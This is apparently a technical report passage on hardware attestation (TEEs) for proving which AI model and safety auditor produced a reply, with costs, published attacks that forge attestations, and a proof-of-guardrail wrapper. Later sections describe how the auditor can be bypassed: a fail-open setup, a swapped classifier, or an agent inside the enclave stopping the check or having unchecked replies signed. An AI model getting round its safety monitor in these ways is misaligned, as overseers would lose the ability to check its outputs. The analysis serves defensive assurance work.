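Running one virtual machine per pod also uses a lot of memory. Wang, Luo and colleagues estimate that each pod needs about 2 extra gigabytes, so a 64-gigabyte machine holds roughly 30 pods. Their system, dstack-capsule, lets several pods share a virtual machine. The virtual machine starts its own system software and then makes an irreversible switch. After the switch, it freezes the last measurement register and rejects any pod that requests special privileges.

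The agent hashes the pod's specification, the file that lists its images, commands and settings. It combines this hash with the pod's identifier and any data the pod supplies, such as D, and puts a hash of the combination into the quote's free bytes. Recording each pod in a register instead would force a verifier to reconstruct the machine's whole history, because pods start and stop over time. The agent gets the requesting pod's identity from the operating system, so one pod can't pose as another.

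The specification also lists the network addresses the pod may contact, so the quote covers that list, whereas it wouldn't cover an ordinary network policy. The insurer could use the list to show that the chat program's pod can't contact M directly, but this wouldn't rule out a route to M from another pod. The hash covers the specification's text, so it fixes the contents of an image only if the specification names that image by hash.

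The paper dstack-capsule, written by people at the companies Phala and OPPO, claims that Confidential Containers verifies the operating system but not the container images. This seems too broad, since the agent's policy can specify which images may run, and NVIDIA's design includes image measurements in the evidence.

*EnclaveX* attests individual processes. A component of the operating system, itself measured at start-up, hashes the running application and sends a signed result to a separate attestation service. The service releases the application's decryption keys only if the hash matches the owner's policy. An administrator who opens a command line in the virtual machine doesn't get those keys. The system also disables the tools for copying the application's memory.

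| What the evidence identifies | Example | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine | TDX alone | Programs and pods that start later |
| A pod with its own virtual machine | Confidential Containers | Separation between containers in the pod, and unsealed settings from the cluster |
| A pod that shares a virtual machine | dstack-capsule | Hardware separation between pods, which software has to provide |
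| A process | *EnclaveX* | Flaws in the application itself |

### A vendor's encrypted model in the insurer's cluster

Attestation can also let an insurer run a closed model on its own machines. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a reference design for this purpose says the design is meant to protect both the vendor's weights, as a cloud API does, and the customer's data, as running open weights on the customer's machines does. The design's open-source implementation had its first general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

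NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives twelve steps, which come down to these:

1. The vendor signs the program that serves M, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which measurements qualify for the decryption key.
2. The insurer's cluster starts the program in a pod with its own confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode.
3. Software in the pod asks a service called the key broker for the key.
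4. The pod obtains a fresh nonce and returns evidence about the processor, the GPU, the operating system, the program and the agent's policy.
5. The key broker has the evidence checked against the reference values and the vendor's policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

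NVIDIA's *Attestation* says that the broker and the service that checks the evidence are parts of Trustee, which by default refuses any request without valid evidence. The test template requires the system to refuse an altered operating-system image or a GPU that is not in confidential mode.

Here the vendor is the main relying party, and the machine it doesn't trust belongs to its customer. Any answer from M also shows the insurer that an approved program has decrypted weights with a key from the broker. It doesn't show which weights the vendor encrypted, since the vendor could have packaged a cheaper model under M's name. To check that, the insurer would need to get a hash of the decrypted weights from the measured program and compare it with an external evaluator's hash.

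NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design doesn't protect against. A malicious program from the vendor could misuse customers' questions, and an honest program could write them to a log. The insurer therefore has to keep control of outgoing connections, which the design allows. A dishonest administrator of the key broker could release the key to the wrong machine, so it matters to the vendor who runs the broker. Physical attacks are also on the list. They matter more here than in a public cloud because the insurer owns the building, and the vendor wants to keep the insurer away from the weights.

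The insurer's administrators can also shut the service down at any time. NVIDIA trusts the cluster's operator to keep the cluster available, but does not trust the operator with the weights, the keys or the contents of protected memory.

### A provider's machine that the customer's side checks

Cohere, a company that develops language models, offers the opposite arrangement in a service called Model Vault Encrypted. The model runs in Cohere's service, and the customer checks the machine before sending any text. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy, a small program that the insurer would run on its own network. The provider's virtual machine generates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The hardware includes the public key in its signed evidence. The proxy checks this evidence, then uses the public key to encrypt the insurer's questions. Load balancers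 can pass the encrypted text along, but only an attested machine can read it.

How the proxy checks the hardware evidence depends on the processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks most of it itself, using an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service called Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. Either way, the evidence has to show that debugging is off, that the GPU is in confidential mode and that the software matches an approved policy. If any of these checks fails, the proxy refuses the connection.

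The AMD version suits the insurer better because it relies on fewer outside parties, but the Intel version gives a regulator better evidence because Intel signs the token. On AMD machines, the proxy signs the result with its own key, and Cohere describes this as a record of the proxy's appraisal rather than a third party's credential. A regulator would therefore want the raw evidence, if the insurer had kept it, to check the hardware's signatures itself.

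Cohere says that the software inside the TEE is open source and reproducible, and that it publishes the expected measurements as signed releases recorded in a public log. An outsider could rebuild the software and compare its measurements with the published ones. This is more than most providers offer, but the insurer would also have to inspect the proxy, since a malicious proxy could approve anything.

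The list of measured items includes the firmware, the operating system, the program that serves the model, the container policy and the GPU's driver, but not the weights. An insurer that wants to make an identity claim would have to find out whether the measured program hashes the weights as it loads them. Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to every response as proof of the policy, hardware and software. Its description doesn't mention a hash of the question and answer. Without one, the certificate would show that an approved machine was in use, but not that the machine produced that particular response.

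### What confidential mode costs

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. The table gives the two sets for the H100. "First token" is the wait before a reply begins, and throughput is the number of tokens the machine produces per second across all users.

| Source | Model and load | First token | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 1 request at a time | 9.2% slower | 15.4% lower |
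| | Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at a time | 16.2% slower | 2.9% lower |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Mistral 7B, 10 requests per second | 21.8% slower | 15.0% lower |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 27.8% slower | 17.5% lower |

The lower rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). Wang and colleagues give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential machine's lower speed, whereas the table divides by the ordinary machine's speed, as Cai and colleagues do. The larger model also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

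Schambach and colleagues measured a bigger slowdown on an H200, a later GPU. The time between tokens grew by 73.9% for single requests and by 35.2% for batches of 64. Nearly all of the slowdown came from confidential mode, because their process-level attestation added no measurable delay.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. On the newer B200, confidential mode reduced performance by 30 to 40% with standard serving software and by 1 to 3% after careful configuration. Most of the avoidable loss comes from sending instructions from the processor to the GPU. Each instruction takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and the test program sent about 181 per step of text generation. A step took 2,644 microseconds normally and 6,358 in confidential mode. When the program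 recorded the sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, those times fell to 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they presumably have an interest in reporting low overhead. But they changed only the confidential settings between paired runs on the same machine, and their explanation is easy to test elsewhere. Splitting a model across GPUs adds separate overhead because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send one another. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

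These figures exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine. Loading M's 140 gigabytes would also take about 14 seconds, at the roughly 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted transfers to one GPU. Even so, a slowdown of a few percent, or a few tens of percent, is tiny compared with the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs.

### Which large providers offer attestation

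Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main reason attestation is rare among the best-known model APIs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) examined four of them: Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. None offered attested inference. Amazon and Google sell TEEs in which customers can run their own programs, but neither has extended them to its model API. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI, and attributes the lack of attested inference to product decisions, since the technology already exists.

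Ansari also found no provider among the four that certifies which weights and TEE produced an individual answer. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's signature lets its API recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back, but a third party can't use it to determine which weights produced the final answer.

Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests on a confidential machine with an H100 that they rented from Google's cloud, which confirms that Google offers the necessary hardware. Attested inference is commercially available from Cohere, which is not one of the four companies. It is harder to confirm that the four offer no attestation, because Ansari relied on the vendors' documentation, which might not mention a service offered under a private contract. A second rater checked seven of the paper's twenty readiness ratings and agreed on five,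 but this tested Ansari's judgements more than the facts behind them.

If M is an open model, the insurer can rent a confidential machine like the one in those tests and load the weights itself. If M is a closed model from one of the four APIs, the insurer would have to negotiate for attestation or rely on queries, signatures and the provider's word.

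## How far the hardware can be trusted

A customer who accepts a hardware quote has to believe several things that the quote can't prove. The most basic is that the keys used to sign the chips' reports are safe. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who steals such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report with any measurement without having the chip. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

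The customer also relies on the chip's firmware. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released fixes for high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the firmware that manages its confidential virtual machines.

With Intel and AMD chips, one company usually signs the measurement and another owns the machine. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon owns the machine, and its own system isolates the program, measures it and signs the result. An insurer that runs G in a Nitro Enclave can show that its own staff haven't altered G. But a customer who is worried about Amazon has only Amazon's assurance that Amazon hasn't interfered.

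The remaining assumptions are that no data leaks through hardware shared by several programs, and that nobody has tampered with the machine itself. Researchers have published attacks on both assumptions since 2025.

### Attacks that need no physical access

A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, for example through timing or power use. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a side-channel attack on Intel TDX by someone who controls the host's system software. It reports notifying six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that it says publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference. Ansari, however, found no documentation of such reliance from either Anthropic or OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to AMD, PowerHooK recovers parts of encryption keys by measuring power use through software, and is another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

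Other attacks change what a protected program does. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a malicious host could run its own code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. It could therefore alter G's verdicts after the hardware had measured an unmodified G. AMD released fixes for most of the affected server chips in July and October 2025. For machines with strict integrity needs, one of the researchers also advised temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Turning it off reduces computing capacity somewhat.

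An attack called Fabricked went further and forged attestations. It worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued firmware updates for Zen 5 and the two generations before it.

Updating a processor's firmware doesn't help if its root secret has leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the keys that sign attestation reports from the secret and the firmware version, so anyone who has the secret could presumably sign reports as if the machine had the latest update.

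### Physical attacks

Most of a server's memory sits outside the processor, so data travels between the two over exposed connections. The data is encrypted, but an attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to observe or disturb the traffic. When current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address, the result is always the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks below to this weakness.

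Intel's earlier chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel changed the design to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Server chips also don't guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this.

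| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Hardware attacked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Secrecy, including the keys that sign attestations |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity, and on Intel the attestation keys too |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Secrecy on both makes, attestation on Intel |
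| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, secrecy, integrity and attestation, with a smaller effect on AMD |

SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects a single process instead of a virtual machine. The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work. The upper limit for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The price for DDRop excludes labour and research. Before TEE.fail, the usual estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

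All four attacks require access to the inside of the machine, though DDRop needs only one brief visit. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's system software, which the machine's administrators already have.

A loss of secrecy exposes what customers wrote on the attacked machine, but forged attestations are worse for assurance claims. Chuang and colleagues took a certification key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked on any computer. A dishonest insurer that did the same could send replies without running G and attach a quote to each. The quotes would pass every check in the customer's app, because the insurer would have filled in the measurements and hashes itself.

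DDRop lets an attacker forge a measurement without a stolen key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software inside and replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. The genuine chip then signs the false measurement. The forgery worked in both TDX's default mode and its stronger "cryptographic integrity" mode, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could read other customers' virtual machines only in the default mode.

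Forging the processor's attestation also defeated GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed the check while running their workloads with no TEE protection. They didn't have to break the GPU's signature, because the processor's report ties a GPU to a particular machine and they could forge that report. An identity claim about M on an attested GPU is therefore no stronger than the attestation of the processor in the same machine.

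### What the vendors answered

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel didn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, because it had stated in 2021 that its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access. It kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports only that NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

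Intel recommended cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop has since shown that this mode doesn't stop forged attestations. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD likewise supplies firmware fixes for another physical attack, even though it calls the attack out of scope.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves were supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. He has a point about the marketing, since vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. But Intel and AMD had published the limits of their designs before these attacks appeared. An insurer that promises its regulator protection against everyone, including the cloud provider, promises more than the chip makers do.

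### Who holds the machine

Intel advises relying parties to understand how well a platform's owner protects it physically. In effect, the chip is meant to stop software attacks, and the owner is responsible for preventing physical tampering. This arrangement doesn't work when the owner is the one suspected of tampering.

Suppose first that the insurer is honest but one of its engineers wants to read what customers write about their illnesses. If G runs in the insurer's server room, the engineer may have both the administrator password and the door key. The insurer can give them to different people, and Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter such attacks in ordinary circumstances. If G runs in a cloud company's data centre, the engineer can't physically reach the machine. A technician there can, but would also need to control the host's software and find the right server among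 thousands. The TEE is useful in both places because without it the engineer could read the messages with just the password.

If the insurer itself is dishonest and the regulator is the relying party, an attestation from the insurer's own server room proves little more than the insurer's signature would. The insurer has the password, the door key and as much time as it wants. The attestation still has some value, since forging it takes skilled people who might later talk, but a company can easily afford the $159 of parts. The same attested sidecar supports a stronger claim in a third party's data centre, because the insurer would need an accomplice on the staff.

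That advantage disappears if the regulator can't tell where a quote came from. A dishonest insurer could rent an attested machine from a reputable cloud company for show, buy a similar server, extract its key and use that key to sign the quotes. Ordinary attestation doesn't rule this out, because it verifies that the hardware is genuine and the software is as expected, but not where the machine is located.

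A related weakness in customers' connections can let a customer's software check a legitimate server but encrypt her text to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on this weakness led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. It occurs in attested TLS, which combines an ordinary secure connection with attestation. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the problem. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. One compromised machine in a poorly guarded room could therefore endanger customers whose software had checked a machine in a well-guarded room.

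A state is harder to guard against, because it can still reach the machine if G is moved to a data centre on its territory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelling access to a machine and tampering with it during delivery among the ways an attacker could install an interposer. A state could also put pressure on a chip maker based in its territory. An insurance regulator will seldom need to plan for this, but a customer who fears surveillance by a foreign government might, and so would the parties to a treaty on AI.

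### The case for relying on TEEs, and the doubts

Gloria Z writes mainly about treaties but also argues for trusted execution environments (TEEs). Companies already use TEEs to sell private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to fix the problems. An auditor could run the same check as a user's app to confirm that every request passes through safety filters, without reading anyone's conversations or waiting for zero-knowledge proofs. In Gloria Z's view, a long list of vulnerabilities needn't mean the approach is broken, because complex systems always have bugs and researchers can find and fix them.

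Two problems remain without a settled solution in this account. The chip makers' keys still require trust, and outsiders can't audit how the companies design and make the chips. Attesting one virtual machine also reveals nothing about others on the same hardware. For the insurer, a second virtual machine could run M without G while the attested one stays in perfect order. For a treaty, the margin is thin. If a data centre hides 1% of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden ones reach a proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in

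$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Ansari is more pessimistic about strong adversaries. *Beyond Training* classifies adversaries by three levels of capability and four roles (developer, deployer, user, or someone who modifies the model). Fifteen of its twenty governance mechanisms use technology already in commercial use, but they count as ready only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The insurer is a deployer, so the more reason the regulator has to suspect the insurer, the weaker the sidecar's evidence is.

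An earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), concludes that TEEs on AI chips still need research before regulators or treaty bodies can rely on them. One of its main reasons, that confidential mode doesn't support workloads on several GPUs, is already dated, because Asad and Grunseid have since measured a model running in confidential mode on eight. The paper's more durable argument is that absolute protection from a state is unrealistic, so governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that cheating leaves signs an inspector can find, as in nuclear inspections.

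The interposers are a hard case for that standard. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. An inspector who opened the server might find an interposer still in its slot, but an attacker who had already extracted a signing key could have removed it months earlier and kept forging reports.

On this evidence, an insurer can reasonably use a TEE to protect against careless administrators, a single dishonest employee or an intruder who gets in over the network. A regulator who suspects the insurer should give little weight to an attestation from hardware in the insurer's own building unless other evidence supports it.

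### Remedies and what they cost

New chips could encrypt memory differently, but this would require new servers, because Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. The new chips would also have to provide strong protection for terabytes of memory, and the difficulty of doing that led to the weaker design.

An easier defence is to refuse old firmware. A quote includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines that lack a fix. This requires constant maintenance, and some machines with honest owners will fail the check until they are updated. Outsiders also don't know what to reject until an attack becomes public. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. A regulator who accepted a quote from an affected machine between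 those dates would have to reconsider it. A witnessed log helps a little, because it can show that a quote existed before the attack became public. These measures don't stop TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine.

The insurer could also run G on two makes of hardware and require matching verdicts with a valid quote from each, so that a stolen Intel key would not be enough to forge a result. This doubles the cost of running G and requires two sets of reference values. If G is a language model, small numerical differences between the machines could also make untampered copies give different verdicts. The method protects best against a flaw or a leaked key at one vendor, and less against an insurer that holds both machines, since researchers have forged attestations on both Intel and AMD hardware. A government that distrusts American chip makers gains little from it, because Intel,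 AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

Proving that the machine is in a known facility addresses custody most directly. *Proof of Cloud* (Chuang et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. A relying party can check that the hardware is in a secure cloud, or accept only listed processors that someone has confirmed are in guarded buildings. Several blockchain projects were adopting both. Intel adds that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold for those platforms. The cloud company would have to publish such a list and update it whenever it replaced a server.

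Measuring signal delay is an alternative that doesn't depend on the cloud company's list. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after t milliseconds puts the chip within

$$d \le \frac{300\,t}{2}\ \text{kilometres}$$

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers that locate chips by timing their replies would cost under a million dollars over several years. A reply after 1 millisecond places the chip within 150 kilometres. That may be enough to identify the country, but not to tell whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or another building across town. A thief with the chip's key could also answer from any nearby computer.

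A list of known machines makes the insurer's claim more credible to the regulator, but it requires trusting whoever runs the building. If that is a cloud company, the insurer must again trust the firm that the TEE was meant to make it unnecessary to trust. That trust is narrower than before, because the company has to guard its servers and keep an honest list of them, while the TEE still limits what its administrators can do through software.

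## Proving that a safety auditor ran

A customer may trust the chip maker and the cloud company but still not know whether the insurer ran G on her reply. The insurer could prove it by running all the software in one TEE and making the code public, but many operators treat an assistant's prompts and tools as trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes a way to prove that a public auditor checked a reply while keeping the assistant itself private.

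### A public wrapper around a private agent

In this design, G sits inside a public program f, the wrapper. The private part, A, is the agent, which here means the assistant with its prompts and settings. Every question, tool call and draft has to pass through f:

1. The insurer publishes f, including G and G's configuration, and starts it in a TEE. The hardware records f's measurement, m.
2. The insurer loads A into the running wrapper as a secret input. The hardware has already taken the measurement, so m reveals nothing about A.
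3. A customer sends a question x. The wrapper runs A, applies G and releases a reply r.
4. The wrapper asks the hardware to sign a document that contains m and the hash
$$d = H(x \,\|\, r)$$
5. The customer's app checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published source code, and recomputes d from the question and the reply.

If everything matches, G was part of the program that produced this reply to this question. As with any quote, someone also has to read f to confirm that it computes d only after G has finished.

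Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on chat platforms. They ran it in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Inside the enclave, a small server sits between OpenClaw and its only configured language model and applies G to everything that passes between them. They also turned off streaming, so G runs on each whole reply before the user sees any of it.

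Sahara AI, where Jin works, lists the contents of the signed document on its project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They include a timestamp, which helps a regulator who didn't choose a nonce, if the regulator trusts Amazon's clock. The document also contains a hash of the full enclave image and a hash of the application code. Sahara AI tells users to compare the application code hash. A user who checks nothing else would presumably miss a change to the enclave's operating system, so comparing both hashes would be safer.

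The demonstration bot on Telegram gives weaker evidence than the design. It supplies an attestation when a user asks for one or when the agent judges a question important enough. The hash covers only the reply, so a dishonest insurer could attach an attested "Yes, your policy covers that" to a different question. The agent also writes the attested text separately from the message the user reads, so the user has to compare the two as well as check the hash. In the published example, a user asks about putting $20,000 into a new crypto token, and both texts start with "No" but continue in different words.

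### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues changed a line of the auditor's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, because the measurement, the signature or the hash no longer matched. Given how hashes and signatures work, any other result would have meant a bug, so the trials show that the software makes its comparisons correctly. None of them attacked the wrapper from inside the enclave or sent a reply that bypassed it.

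The delay measurements used two auditors, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is an open classifier with 8 billion weights that labels text safe or unsafe. Loki is an open-source tool that extracts factual claims from a reply and searches the web to check them.

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 verdict | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply (safety test) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
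| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply (fact test) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Creating the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. One reply, one Llama Guard verdict and one attestation therefore add up to about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 without the TEE. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the network proxies the enclave needs. The percentages are rough because reply times in the safety test varied by well over a second. Loki would be too slow for most chats even without a TEE.

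The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for a machine that would be enough to run OpenClaw normally. It needs the larger machine because its whole runtime, including a Linux kernel, has to stay in memory. Over a 30-day month, the larger machine costs about $138 and the smaller one about $7.50. That difference would hardly matter to an insurer, but it might to somebody who runs a free bot.

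### The classifier outside the enclave

The machine could be this small because no language model ran on it. OpenClaw used GPT-5.1 through an API, and the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, the marketplace from the Gemini experiment. The enclave therefore contained only the code that called the classifier, read its verdict and acted on it. The attestation proves that this code ran and made the call, but not which classifier answered.

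If the company behind OpenRouter's address replaced Llama Guard 3 with a 4-bit version, or with a program that answers "safe" to everything, the customer's app would still accept every attestation, because the wrapper would be the same and m wouldn't change. One-word verdicts would also make the replacement hard to detect from outside. The attestation doesn't identify M either, because GPT-5.1 also ran remotely.

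Jin and colleagues suggest certificate pinning, where the wrapper accepts only a particular server certificate. This would show that the wrapper reached the genuine API, but not where OpenRouter sent the text next. They leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside APIs listed in the source code. The evidence still has some value against a dishonest insurer, because the insurer can't alter a disinterested company's verdict. It would have almost none if the wrapper sent the text to a server that the insurer controlled, so whoever reads the code has to check the address.

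The insurer could instead load the classifier inside the TEE and have the measured code hash its weights. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take 16 gigabytes, so this would need a more expensive machine than the one in the experiment. Alternatively, the classifier's host could run it in a separate TEE, and the wrapper could check that TEE's measurement before sending anything. Xie and colleagues prove for their router that text reaches only the audited program unless an attacker forges attestation evidence, forges a signature or finds two programs with the same hash. Such a router would secure the route to the classifier, but the classifier would still need its own attestation.

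A regulator could use less compute by rerunning some logged texts on its own copy of Llama Guard 3 and checking whether its verdicts often differ from the logged ones.

### Execution and safety

Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. An auditor can run and still misclassify content. In the researchers' tests on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and an AI model, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.59).

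Suppose M writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are unsafe. G catches about 27 and misses 23. Applying the precision directly gives 27/0.59 ≈ 46 flagged replies, so about 19 of them would be safe. But precision depends on how common unsafe content is. The published figures imply that it made up about 23% of the test set, compared with 5% here. When unsafe replies are rarer, there are more safe ones for G to flag by mistake. A better starting point is that Llama Guard 3 passed 89% of the safe examples. If it also flags 11% of the insurer's 950 safe replies, that comes to about 105:

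| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 105 | 132 |
| Passed | 23 | 845 | 868 |

Only a fifth of the flagged replies are unsafe. The 868 unflagged replies reach customers with a valid attestation, and 2.6% of them are unsafe, down from 5% without G. Halving the rate is useful, but a "verified" badge on all 868 would probably give customers too much confidence. The insurer would also need to measure error rates on its own customers' conversations, which may be very different from those in ToxicChat.

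Switching auditors changes the mix of errors. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but also flagged 39% of the true ones. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls unsafe content that gets through "residual risk" and counts wrongly blocked content and added delay as "usability loss". It describes perfect detection as infeasible because natural language is too complex and ambiguous.

A dishonest developer can also tune an agent's replies until they pass an auditor whose code is public. In response, Jin and colleagues recommend that relying parties require proofs for open-source auditors that the research community considers best practice, judging by shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. That would help customers who can't evaluate an auditor themselves, but they would still need its error rates to know how far to trust a proven result.

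### Unmeasured code inside the enclave

The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which has to stay secret, but the agent shares the enclave with the auditor. If the insurer's agent is only a prompt, it can normally do no worse than produce bad drafts for G to check. An agent that can run commands might, without changing the measurement, stop the server that applies G, change G's settings in memory, or have the hardware sign a reply that G never checked.

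*ClawGuard*, Jin's announcement of the prototype, therefore makes the assurance conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". Jin and colleagues recommend restricting the agent to prompts and other files that can't run as programs. They add that the wrapper must have no vulnerabilities that would let the agent get around G.

The restriction would hardly affect the insurer if its assistant only drafts answers. But people use OpenClaw largely because it can execute tasks, and the announcement lists stronger limits on execution as future work. An operator that needs an agent to execute tasks could run the agent's tools in a separate machine or TEE, where commands couldn't reach G, and pass the results back as text.

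### When the auditor doesn't answer

G may crash, respond too slowly or return output that the wrapper can't read. *Countermind* (2025), a design for protecting language models, distinguishes between fail-closed systems, which then block the request, and fail-open systems, which continue without the check.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in what programmers send to AI coding agents. The filter is fail-closed, meaning that it blocks the message after a network error, an unreadable answer, an unknown verdict or a wait of more than 10 seconds. The paper's reasoning is that leaked data can't be recalled, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer. A 10-second limit would be too short for Loki, whose checks averaged 20 seconds in the enclave.

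Commercial products differ in what they do by default when a safety auditor fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, a request still completed if the filter was down or too slow. The response had the usual success code but included an error message indicating that the contents had not been filtered. An application that didn't look for this message would treat the reply as checked. LiteLLM, a gateway program for language models, has different defaults for different auditors. Its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes an integration that lets the request proceed and logs that the auditor failed to respond. Its *Vigil Guard* describes one that returns an error and sends nothing unscanned to the model. If an insurer switched from one to the other without changing the setting, its claim about the auditor's coverage would mean something different.

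Blocking doesn't always stop the whole reply. If the insurer sets the Cygnal integration to fail closed and G fails partway through a streamed reply, the customer gets an error but may already have read the first part.

Suppose G is unreachable for 0.1% of the 100,000 replies that M drafts in a month. A fail-closed service withholds those 100 replies, while a fail-open service sends them unchecked. If 5% of them are unsafe, the fail-open service sends 5 unsafe replies, about 3 of which Llama Guard 3 would have caught. An insurer might reasonably decide that answering the other 95 customers is worth that risk, particularly if some are asking how to shut off the water. But then it can't claim that G checked every reply. The outages may also not be random, since an attacker who can overload G can choose when the checks stop.

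A fail-open wrapper, which releases the reply when it can't reach the classifier, can undermine the execution proof. The insurer controls the enclave's network connection, so it can cut the route to an outside classifier at any time. The customer then receives an unchecked reply with a valid attestation. The hash d covers the question and the reply but not G's verdict, so the signed document doesn't show that the check failed.

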